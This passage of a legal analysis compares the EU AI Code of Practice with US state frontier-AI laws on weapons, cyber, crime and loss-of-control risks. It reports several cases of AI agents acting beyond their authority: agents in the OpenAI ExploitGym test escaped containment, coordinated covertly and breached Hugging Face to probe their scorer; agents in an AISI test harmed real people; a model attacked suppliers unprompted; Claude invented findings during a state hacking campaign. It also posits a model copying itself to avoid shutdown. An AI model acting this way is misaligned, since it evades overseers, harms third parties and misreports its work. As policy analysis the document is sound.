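A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to use its list or its tiers, but Article 55 of the AI Act still requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including "their sources", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, the Commission assesses the "alternative adequate means of compliance" that such a provider offers, unless the provider follows a European harmonised standard.

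Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, helps interpret this definition but creates no separate duty. The Code cites it as part of the basis for its list of risks.

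A developer that has not signed the Code could use the definition of systemic risk to argue that one of the four specified risks is not systemic for its model. Suppose the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but a much weaker model that anyone can download explains it equally well. The developer could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires. The Commission might reply that the advanced model can also guide a person through failed attempts, which the weaker one cannot do. A signatory can raise the weaker model in its analysis, but it must still list chemical weapons as a systemic risk.

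This freedom is limited in practice. The European Commission suggests that non-signatories do a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models. A non-signatory that ignored harmful manipulation would have to explain the omission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as "a minimum standard of practice" that could shape expectations worldwide.

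The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler represents such providers before the office, so this reading is informed, but it is not the office's own statement of the law.

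The European Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it may manage a risk without tiers if its own method works as well. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's stated objectives.

### How the list can change

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes of practice. The European Commission has said the office will review this code at least every two years. If that period runs from publication, the first review is due by July 2027.

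If the Code were revised, the Commission would share the new text with existing signatories and invite them to sign it, but the revision would not bind them automatically. A signatory may also withdraw from the Code at any time. A company that objected to a fifth specified risk could therefore decline to sign the new version, whereas a fourth prong in an American statute would bind every covered developer.

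The AI Office can influence the list without a revision. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with the office's guidance on the AI Act, so the office could explain, for example, how many hospitals an attack must hit before it is "large-scale". The office can also send signatories information about a new danger, which they must consider in their open search. They would still decide whether the danger was a systemic risk, and they would not have to set tiers for it.

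As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have issued guidance on the four risks themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about outside evaluators' qualifications and independence.

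Campaigners were also focused on enforcement in late 2026. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they asked the EU to enforce the existing Code in full, with fines and removal from the market if necessary, and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their test results.

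## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The four instruments agree more closely on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than on any other risk, but the Code's wording is much broader than the other three's.

The state laws apply when a model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of one of these weapons. The Code applies to the risk of a model "enabling" attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve.

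| | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Gives expert-level assistance | Enables an attack or accident |
| Stages | Creation and release | Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use |
| Objects | Weapons | Weapons and related materials |
| Accidents | Count only if they involve a weapon | Count expressly |
| Published information | Does not count if a source other than a foundation model offers it in substantially similar form | No exclusion |

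The stages matter when a model helps with only part of a plot, for example by helping a group plan the theft of radioactive material from a hospital. The Code covers this directly because it lists both acquisition and materials. Under the state laws, the developer would have to treat the theft as the first step in creating a weapon. That is reasonable if the group means to build a weapon, but the theft alone does not create one.

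The state laws cover the "release" of a weapon as well as its creation, so they extend to a model that helps a group spread an agent someone else made. Some summaries omit release. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert, mentions only help in creating a weapon, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers both.

The state laws and the Code also use different baselines for a model's help. The state laws compare it with the help an expert could provide, while the Code compares attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. A model that has only a good student's knowledge but keeps answering questions might fall short of expert level and still make an attack much easier for a beginner.

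### What "expert-level" could mean

None of the three statutes defines "expert-level". The term could mean that a model qualifies if it advises as well as a human expert would, whoever is asking, or that it qualifies only if its advice is useful to someone who is already an expert.

"Expert-level" is better read as describing the quality of the assistance than the skill of the person receiving it. Grammatically, it modifies "assistance". The California Assembly committee's example of a frontier model guiding a person through making a new pathogen also makes more sense if that person needs guidance. Researchers use similar language in the same way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger as "expert-level support on tasks that historically required expert assistance". If the phrase referred to the recipient's skill,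 the law would not cover assistance to beginners, who far outnumber experts.

This reading still leaves developers to decide which expert to compare the model with. A technician who has grown cells for ten years and a professor who designs new viruses are both experts, but they would give different help. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test of practical virology advice. This suggests that the model can give expert-level advice on virology in general, but it doesn't establish that the model could give equally good advice on making a weapon, which involves many other problems.

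Legislators could have avoided the phrase, as a separate Illinois bill does. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* refers to the "creation or use" of such a weapon, and its test is whether a model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Under that wording, mediocre help would count if it made the difference between failure and success.

### A beginner and a known agent

The wordings are easier to compare on particular cases. In each one below, assume that the harm would exceed the American harm floor.

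In the first case, a person with no laboratory training wants to make a well-known biological agent. The model guides them through the work and suggests what to change each time an attempt fails. This is a central case under the Code because the model helps them past a difficulty that would have stopped most people. The state laws also cover it if the guidance is as good as an expert's.

The exclusion for public information shouldn't apply to advice on why this person's third attempt failed, even though scientists have published the basic method. No publication contains that advice, which depends on what the person told the model and perhaps on photographs they uploaded. A developer that wants to use the exclusion therefore needs to examine whole conversations, because testing single factual questions would miss the most useful help.

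### An expert and a new agent

Suppose a trained microbiologist wants to alter a pathogen in a way nobody has published, and the model helps with the design. The assistance is expert-level on either reading of the phrase, and the exclusion does not cover new information. The developer's best argument under the state laws would be that the microbiologist could have succeeded alone, so the model did not materially contribute.

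The Code covers people who already have the training mainly through its second example, an increase in potential impact. A model may greatly increase the impact such a person could have, even though it hardly changes their barrier to entry. The Code also lists "design" as a separate stage. A signatory that tested its model only with beginners would miss the danger from trained users.

### A laboratory accident

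If a model gave a vaccine laboratory bad advice on containing a dangerous pathogen, and the pathogen escaped and killed 300 people, the state laws probably would not cover it, because nobody was creating or releasing a weapon. The statutes do not define "weapon", but the word ordinarily implies intent to harm.

The prong does cover an accident that happens while terrorists are building a weapon with the model's expert-level help. The model has assisted in creating the weapon, and the prong does not require a deliberate release.

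The Code expressly covers accidents, so a signatory should consider the vaccine laboratory. The Code introduces its examples with "includes", so they are not exhaustive, even though the first mentions only "malicious actors".

The scope of "accidents" is less clear. If a model makes an error while running a chemical plant and the leak poisons a nearby town, most people would call that a chemical accident. Under the recitals, signatories are to resolve doubts about the list in good faith, in light of the AI Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. A signatory might therefore conclude that a leak at one plant is not a risk that spreads at scale. That conclusion would be much weaker if hundreds of plants used the same model.

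### A model that repeats published information

When a model answers a question about a nerve agent by repeating information from an encyclopedia, the state laws exclude the resulting risk, so a developer can leave that risk out of its framework.

The Code has no such exclusion, but the practical difference may be small. Repeating information from an encyclopedia is unlikely to lower barriers "significantly", and a signatory can show this with web searches and literature reviews. The main difference is that the signatory has to do the analysis and report it, while the American developer can start from the position that the law does not apply.

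Some sources will be hard to classify under the exclusion. A method might appear only in an untranslated thesis in one university's library, and the statutes do not specify whether that makes it "publicly accessible". The exclusion is also hard to apply when a public source contains a model's own output. Suppose someone posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on a forum, and a second model later repeats it. If the forum counts as a separate source even though the information came from a foundation model, every dangerous answer that leaks onto the web narrows what the law covers. A court could avoid that result by tracing the information to its origin, but developers often could not trace it.

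### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Uplift is the ability a model gives a person beyond what other available means would provide. The most direct way to measure it is to give two similar groups the same task and let only one use the model.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates, in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks between June and August 2025.

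Participants worked alone on five tasks, and staff gave them goals but no instructions. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) represented the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The study's main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that fell just short of statistical significance.

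Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made people less likely to succeed. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests that the models helped people make progress even when they did not finish.

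The trial does not rule out that the models gave meaningful help. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

They also did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the results don't show whether a model would help someone obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Acquisition is one of the stages that the Code requires signatories to consider.

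The effect may have been small partly because beginners could not tell good advice from bad. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it than by reading about it. The trial did not test experts, who would be better at spotting the errors, so it may understate how much the models would help trained people.

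### Why tests on paper give a different answer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when beginners worked on biology problems at a computer. Their 57 participants answered questions and completed design and coding tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Expert results were available for four of the eight problem sets, and beginners with models beat the experts on three of them, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. Models working alone often did better than the beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners were not using the models' full abilities.

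The two results are compatible, because succeeding in a laboratory takes more than knowing the right answer. They also relate to different parts of the American definition. The computer study is evidence that the models could give expert-level help with some biology problems. The laboratory trial is more relevant to whether such help would materially contribute to real harm, because causing that harm requires someone to succeed in the physical work.

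The choice of test could decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the hypothetical company sets its threshold at the point where beginners with its model do twice as well as beginners with only the internet. The models of mid-2025 would be over that threshold in the computer study, where even the bottom of the plausible range was above two. They would appear to be under it in the laboratory trial, where the best estimate was 1.4. The two studies used several of the same models. Neither the state laws nor the Code specifies which kind of test to use.

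The Code lists using large enough samples and measuring statistical power among the ways a signatory can show that its evaluations are sound. Some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. If a trial with 153 people could easily miss a doubling in the odds of success, a trial with 10 is a poor basis for concluding that a model is safe.

Both studies denied the comparison group any use of AI. This closely matches the American exclusion, because a developer cannot cite another foundation model as the public source. Under the Code, a signatory may also consider what rival models can do. A signatory that let the comparison group use a free rival model would probably measure less uplift from its own model, even though its model was no safer.

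Both studies tested models from mid-2025, more than a year before the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools built for biology make fewer errors. A developer releasing a model in 2027 could reuse their method but would need new results for its own model.

### Whether one domain hides four

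The instruments treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one domain, but biology gets most of the attention. The findings that open California's law, in the copy published by AGORA, mention "biological attacks" but none of the other three. The Code's recitals use biosecurity as their example of reducing a danger without losing useful abilities. Scott Wisor told a hearing on the Illinois law that three leading developers had reported that their models could meaningfully help build a biological weapon, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Both uplift studies above covered only biology.

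A model's results on a biology test are a poor guide to the risk it poses with the other weapons, because the obstacles to making them are different. Laboratory skill is a large part of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, and a model might supply some of it. The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is obtaining suitable material, which governments guard closely. Radiological weapons also depend on access to material, but many hospitals and factories hold radioactive sources. Chemical weapons are closer to biological ones because knowing how to make them matters, but they require a chemist's skills.

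Nuclear weapons are also harder to test for. Governments classify much of the relevant information, so without official help a company might be unable to tell whether its model's answer was correct. A low score might then reflect a weak test rather than a safe model.

The state laws list the four kinds of weapon as alternatives, joined by "or". If a model poses a foreseeable and material risk of helping with a chemical weapon, the developer's framework has to address that risk, even if it covers biological weapons thoroughly. The developer could leave out radiological weapons if it had good reason to think the risk was immaterial. A lack of published tests is not a good reason, because it gives no information about the model.

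The EU Code of Practice requires at least one tier for each specified risk, and it treats all four kinds of weapon as a single risk. On a literal reading, one tier for biology would be enough. But the tiers must also be "appropriate", and the recitals call for precaution where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The AI Office could therefore argue that a signatory with only a biology tier had not done enough.

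The gap would matter if the hypothetical company trained its next model heavily on chemistry. The model might become much better at helping with chemical weapons while its biology score stayed the same. With only a biology tier, the company would see no change and keep its ordinary safeguards. With a separate chemistry tier, it would detect the improvement, but the Code does not expressly require one.

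## Cyberattack and other crimes committed by a model

The American definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks and other crimes committed by a model only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition does not apply to the part of the definition that covers weapons.

The Code of Practice is mainly concerned with models that help attackers. It defines its specified risk of cyber offence as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". A model can enable an attack without accessing the victim's network, for example by finding software flaws for human hackers. Two developers could therefore both have a "cyber" section in their frameworks but test for different dangers.

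### Attacks by a model and attacks with its help

Samwald and colleagues' definition of cyber offence includes the same two effects as the weapons risk, lower barriers to entry and greater impact. Its examples are automated discovery of software flaws, writing code that exploits them, use in live operations, and scaling up attacks. The definition contains the phrase "including on critical systems", and under the chapter's glossary whatever follows "including" is a minimum, so a signatory can't leave out attacks on power grids and similar infrastructure.

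The difference matters most for a model that is excellent at finding software flaws but fails partway through a long attack. It could not do much damage on its own, so an American developer could reasonably leave it out of the framework. But it might be very dangerous if skilled hackers used it, and the Code covers that risk.

The gap is smaller for a model that can complete a whole attack by itself. A framework must address foreseeable risks, and a developer can foresee that someone will give such a model a target and leave it running. The prong does not require the model to choose the target or start the attack on its own initiative. This reading fits the opening findings of the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which include "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers from "malicious uses and malfunctions". California's Attorney General might cite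 that finding to argue that the law also covers human-directed hacking, but a finding can't override the words of the definition. The matching finding in the New York State Senate's text gives no examples.

The hypothetical company's test, in which a model attacks forty practice networks without human help, is a suitable measure of the risk covered by the American laws. As a signatory to the EU Code of Practice, the company would also need to know how much better human attackers do with the model than without it.

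Neither California nor New York defines "cyberattack", which could matter when an authorised security test goes wrong. If a hospital hires a firm to test its network and the firm's unsupervised model accidentally destroys patient records, most people would call that an accident, because the hospital had agreed to the test. If the model strays into a supplier's network without permission, "cyberattack" fits much better.

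### Three attacks compared

In the cases below, an "agent" is a model that pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools.

| Attack | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A gang directs a model step by step and causes $1.2 billion in damage | Outside the definition, because people are in charge | Covered if the model significantly helped the gang |
| An unsupervised agent causes $1.2 billion in damage | Covered if it is a single incident and the losses count as property | Covered, but possibly as loss of control and not as cyber offence |
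| An unsupervised agent causes $5 million in damage | Below the harm floor | Uncertain, because the attack may not be "large-scale" |

The gang's attack exceeds the harm floor by $200 million but satisfies none of the prongs. The gang supervises the model throughout, and the model does what the gang wants, so it isn't evading its user's control. Under the Code, the answer depends on how much the model contributed. The model enabled very little if the gang's members were experts who could have done the same damage without it, but it greatly increased their impact if it let four people do the work of forty.

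In the case of the unsupervised agent, the American developer's best remaining argument is that lost sales don't count as damage to property. If $700 million of the total is destroyed data and equipment and $500 million is lost sales, the damage would then fall below the floor.

The word "enabling" makes the same attack hard to classify under the Code. If a person launched the agent, the model enabled that person. But if nobody asked for an attack, the model carried one out without enabling anyone, and loss of control may be the better category. Signatories agree to interpret the Code according to its purpose, which supports covering the attack under either category. However, a signatory may have set different tiers and safeguards for the two risks, so its choice of category could affect what it has to do.

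The $5 million attack is 0.5% of the American floor. A developer should still not dismiss it, because an agent that can do this to one company might do it to 250, for a total of $1.25 billion. If the agent attacked the companies one by one, the developer could argue that these were separate incidents, as with the eight-month fraud.

The states might not learn of a $5 million attack. Developers must report certain incidents involving death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. They would probably not have to report a purely financial attack of this size unless the model also deceived its developer.

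Under the Code, an attack that costs one firm $5 million is unlikely to be "large-scale". An attack might qualify if the agent took $1,000 from each of 5,000 small businesses, or if it cut off a city's water, even with little financial loss.

### What counts as meaningful oversight

Many real attacks will fall between those in which criminals direct every step and those in which an AI agent acts unsupervised. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

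The group built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at times performing several operations per second.

People chose the targets, though, and approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen login details, and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

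Whether this was meaningful oversight depends on whether one measures the human share of the work or human control over decisions. Humans did a small share of the work, and in only a few minutes, nobody could have checked most of what Claude did. But they had substantial control over decisions, because the attack was not supposed to advance past certain points until a person agreed. Anthropic describes the oversight both ways, referring to break-ins with "minimal human oversight" and to "autonomous operations with human supervision".

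Control over decisions is the better measure under the statutes. A supervisor is normally responsible for work that someone else does, and one who can refuse permission at each important stage has real power over the result. The cyberattack prong applies only if oversight, intervention and supervision are all absent, so one meaningful form of involvement takes an attack outside it. On this reading, the prong did not cover the conduct in GTG-1002's campaign. The wording of California's July 2025 draft, which referred to "limited human intervention" for some crimes, fits the campaign much better. The final wording became law weeks before Anthropic published its account.

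The operators also had to stay involved to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. As models become more reliable, attackers may begin to approve each stage without looking, and their approval would then no longer be meaningful oversight.

The campaign probably falls outside the American definition for another reason. Anthropic gives no figure for the damage. Spies usually copy data without destroying it, and it is unclear whether an organisation that still has its data has suffered a "loss of" property.

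The campaign is much closer to a central case under the Code. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind, which fits the Code's reference to lowering barriers to entry. Coordinating the tools against many targets at once took considerable skill, though a signatory might object that the attack was not "sophisticated" because the group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. All these details come from Anthropic, whose models the group misused and which could see only how the group used Claude.

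The statutes also do not specify whose oversight counts. A developer would have only a weak argument that its own staff oversee every customer's agent by reviewing conversations that its filters flag, since reviewing a few suspicious conversations is very different from supervising an attack as it happens. If that argument succeeded, the prong would hardly ever apply to a model that a developer hosts.

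An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raises a similar problem. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in one of its cyber tests "took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes, including monitoring tests in real time. Staff had designed the test and were responsible for it, but that does not show that anyone was watching closely enough to intervene. A developer whose internal test caused serious damage in similar circumstances would struggle to claim meaningful oversight.

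### How close models are to attacking alone

AISI measures autonomous attacks on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

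A month later, a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* combines these results with a separate set of shorter tasks. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that trend. The estimate for the longest tasks is uncertain because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more.

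AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, represents a better protected company that does commercially sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planned route for the attacker. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models received only an objective, which was to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

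On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

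The test was easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to gain themselves, although they still had no login details. Automated protection was running, but no security team was there to notice and respond. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

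AISI disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. But this is the right way to test for setting a threshold, because the statutes tie thresholds to a model's capabilities and deal with safeguards separately. A developer could not easily claim its model was below a hacking threshold just because the public version refuses to hack.

These results are strong evidence that some models can attack a network without human help once someone gives them a goal. They are weaker evidence of a catastrophic risk as the American laws define it, because AISI did not measure damage. Losing control of one small company's network is more like the $5 million attack than the $1.2 billion one. But the low cost makes repetition a concern. At the median price, 250 successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $42,000, although nobody has shown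 that 250 real networks would be as easy to enter.

Help Net Security reports no measurement of how much the models could help a human attacker, which is the main omission for the Code's purposes. AISI did suggest that human guidance could improve the models' results.

A model's ability to attack is also different from its tendency to attack without being asked. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A developer that tested only whether its model can attack when told to would miss this behaviour.

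### Murder, assault, extortion and theft

The four crimes in the American prong partly overlap with cyberattack. A model that locks a company's files and demands a ransom also commits extortion, so the lack of a definition of "cyberattack" matters less in that case.

The list of other crimes adds most to "cyberattack" when a model misuses access it already has. Suppose a pension fund lets an agent make payments, and the agent moves $1.3 billion into accounts it controls. "Cyberattack" is a poor description because the agent has not broken into anything, but a human employee who did this would be committing theft. The statutes expressly include "theft by false pretense", so they would also cover an agent that obtained the money by lying.

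The Code has no equivalent list of crimes. Its cyber offence category does not fit the pension case well, so a signatory would have to treat the case as loss of control or identify it through the open search for other systemic risks. That search must draw on examples that include risks to "economic security". The Code also lists "lawlessness" (a tendency to act without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legally protected interests) and the level of human oversight, but only as sources of risk, so neither needs its own tier.

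The crimes are hard to apply to a model because murder and theft usually depend on a person's state of mind. The pension agent might have moved the money because it misread its instructions, and a human who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of theft. A model managing a hospital's electricity might cut power to a ward's ventilators to meet an energy target, killing 60 patients. A person who did that could be guilty of murder if they knew the patients would die, but might not be if they did not realise the ventilators were connected. The statutes do not explain how to decide what a model knew or intended. They also name the crimes without citing a criminal code, so each state may apply its own definitions.

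A threshold for "murder" or "theft" would be hard to write, but developers can more easily test the abilities that would make such crimes possible, such as working for hours without help, moving money and operating machinery. The invented company could give its agent control of a simulated payment system and check whether it takes money when that would help it reach its goal.

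## Loss of control

The American statutes and the EU Code of Practice both cover loss of control. The American provision applies when a model is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so it depends on how the model behaves. The Code's specified risk is "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whatever the reason.

### Evading control and losing it

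Suppose a company decides to retire a model, and the model copies itself to a rented server to keep running. Both wordings cover this case because the model has evaded its developer's control and the developer can no longer shut it down.

The Code is broader when people lose control of a model that has done nothing to escape. For example, hundreds of ports might hand their scheduling to one model and dismiss the staff who did it. A few years later, nobody could switch the model off without stopping a large share of trade. The American prong would not apply, because the model has not evaded anyone. Under the Code, a signatory would have to consider whether humans could still shut the model down "reliably". It could answer that the switch still works and only the consequences of using it have changed, and the Code's wording does not clearly exclude that answer.

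The EU Code and the American laws also differ on faults. If a software error makes a model miss one stop command in twenty, its operators do not have reliable control. An American developer could argue that the model is broken rather than "evading" control, since "evading" suggests some purpose. The findings at the start of California's law give some support to a wider reading that includes faults, because they list loss of control among the dangers from misuse and malfunctions.

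The words "or user" create a different problem. When a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its developer's rules, the model obeys its user but arguably evades its developer. If that counted, the control prong would cover a great deal of human-directed hacking, and the cyberattack prong's "no meaningful human oversight" condition would have little effect. A court would probably prefer a narrower reading that treats the user, rather than the model, as having evaded the developer's controls.

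Theft of a model's weights fits neither description well, because the thieves can still direct their copy. The Code deals with theft mainly through its security commitments. These also require signatories to protect weights against "insider threats", which Samwald and colleagues define to include hostile operations by AI models and a model removing its own weights from secure storage.

### Models that never leave the company

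A model can escape control before any customer has used it, and the American statutes have several provisions on internal use. Section 22757.12(a)(10) of California's code requires developers to address internal use and circumvented oversight. Subsection (a)(4) requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The Illinois text has the same wording.

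None of this requires a developer to publish anything about a particular internal model, however capable it is. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and the definition of "deploy" excludes sharing a model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation.

California can learn about such a model from the summaries of internal-use assessments that large developers send to its Office of Emergency Services. But a developer has to summarise only "any assessment" it has made, so a developer that has made none may have nothing to send. The public will not see the summaries, because SB 53, in AGORA's copy, exempts them from the state's public records law.

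The statutes don't define "extensively" or specify whether testing a model counts as using it internally. If a company runs 20,000 copies of a new model for a week to measure its hacking ability, the use is extensive in scale, but the company could call it development. The definition of catastrophic risk covers both development and use, so the framework has to address the danger in either case. The distinction matters more for the review under section 22757.12(a)(4), because a company that reviews its safeguards only before employees start using a model for everyday work will already have finished its riskiest tests.

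### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with an evaluation called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data.

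METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Many had been given impossible tasks, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI put more weight on another motive, which was to find solutions to the test.

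Three researchers carried out METR's investigation over six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

The phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer" naturally describes what the agents did. Their actions also resembled the conduct covered by the prong on autonomous cyberattack, because they took what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls "dangerous actions that no human directed".

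The breach also fits the Code's wording, under which losing any one of the abilities to "direct, modify, or shut down" is enough. Humans plainly lost the ability to direct the agents reliably. They could still shut the agents down, but only after they noticed. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It reported that it had shut down the affected family of models by 23 July, then found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

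SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The harm was far below the minimum set by the American laws. No deaths or injuries were reported, and the theft of code and credentials from one company is very unlikely to have caused $1 billion in damage. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to relate to hacking tests.

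The floor affects incident reports and a developer's framework differently. For most incident reports, the harm must already have happened, but a framework must address foreseeable risks. The developer therefore has to consider what similar agents could do to a more fragile target, such as a hospital network or a power company. After July 2026, it would be hard to argue that an escape during testing is unforeseeable.

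### Whether the breach was reportable

California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering them. An earlier printing of the Illinois bill lists the same four but sets a 72-hour deadline.

| Reportable incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or removal of, model weights, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was reported hurt |
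| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the harm was far below the floor |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | No, because nobody was reported hurt |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguably |

The deception category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception does not count if it happens during a test that the developer designed to bring it out. It must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, but it doesn't have to cause any harm.

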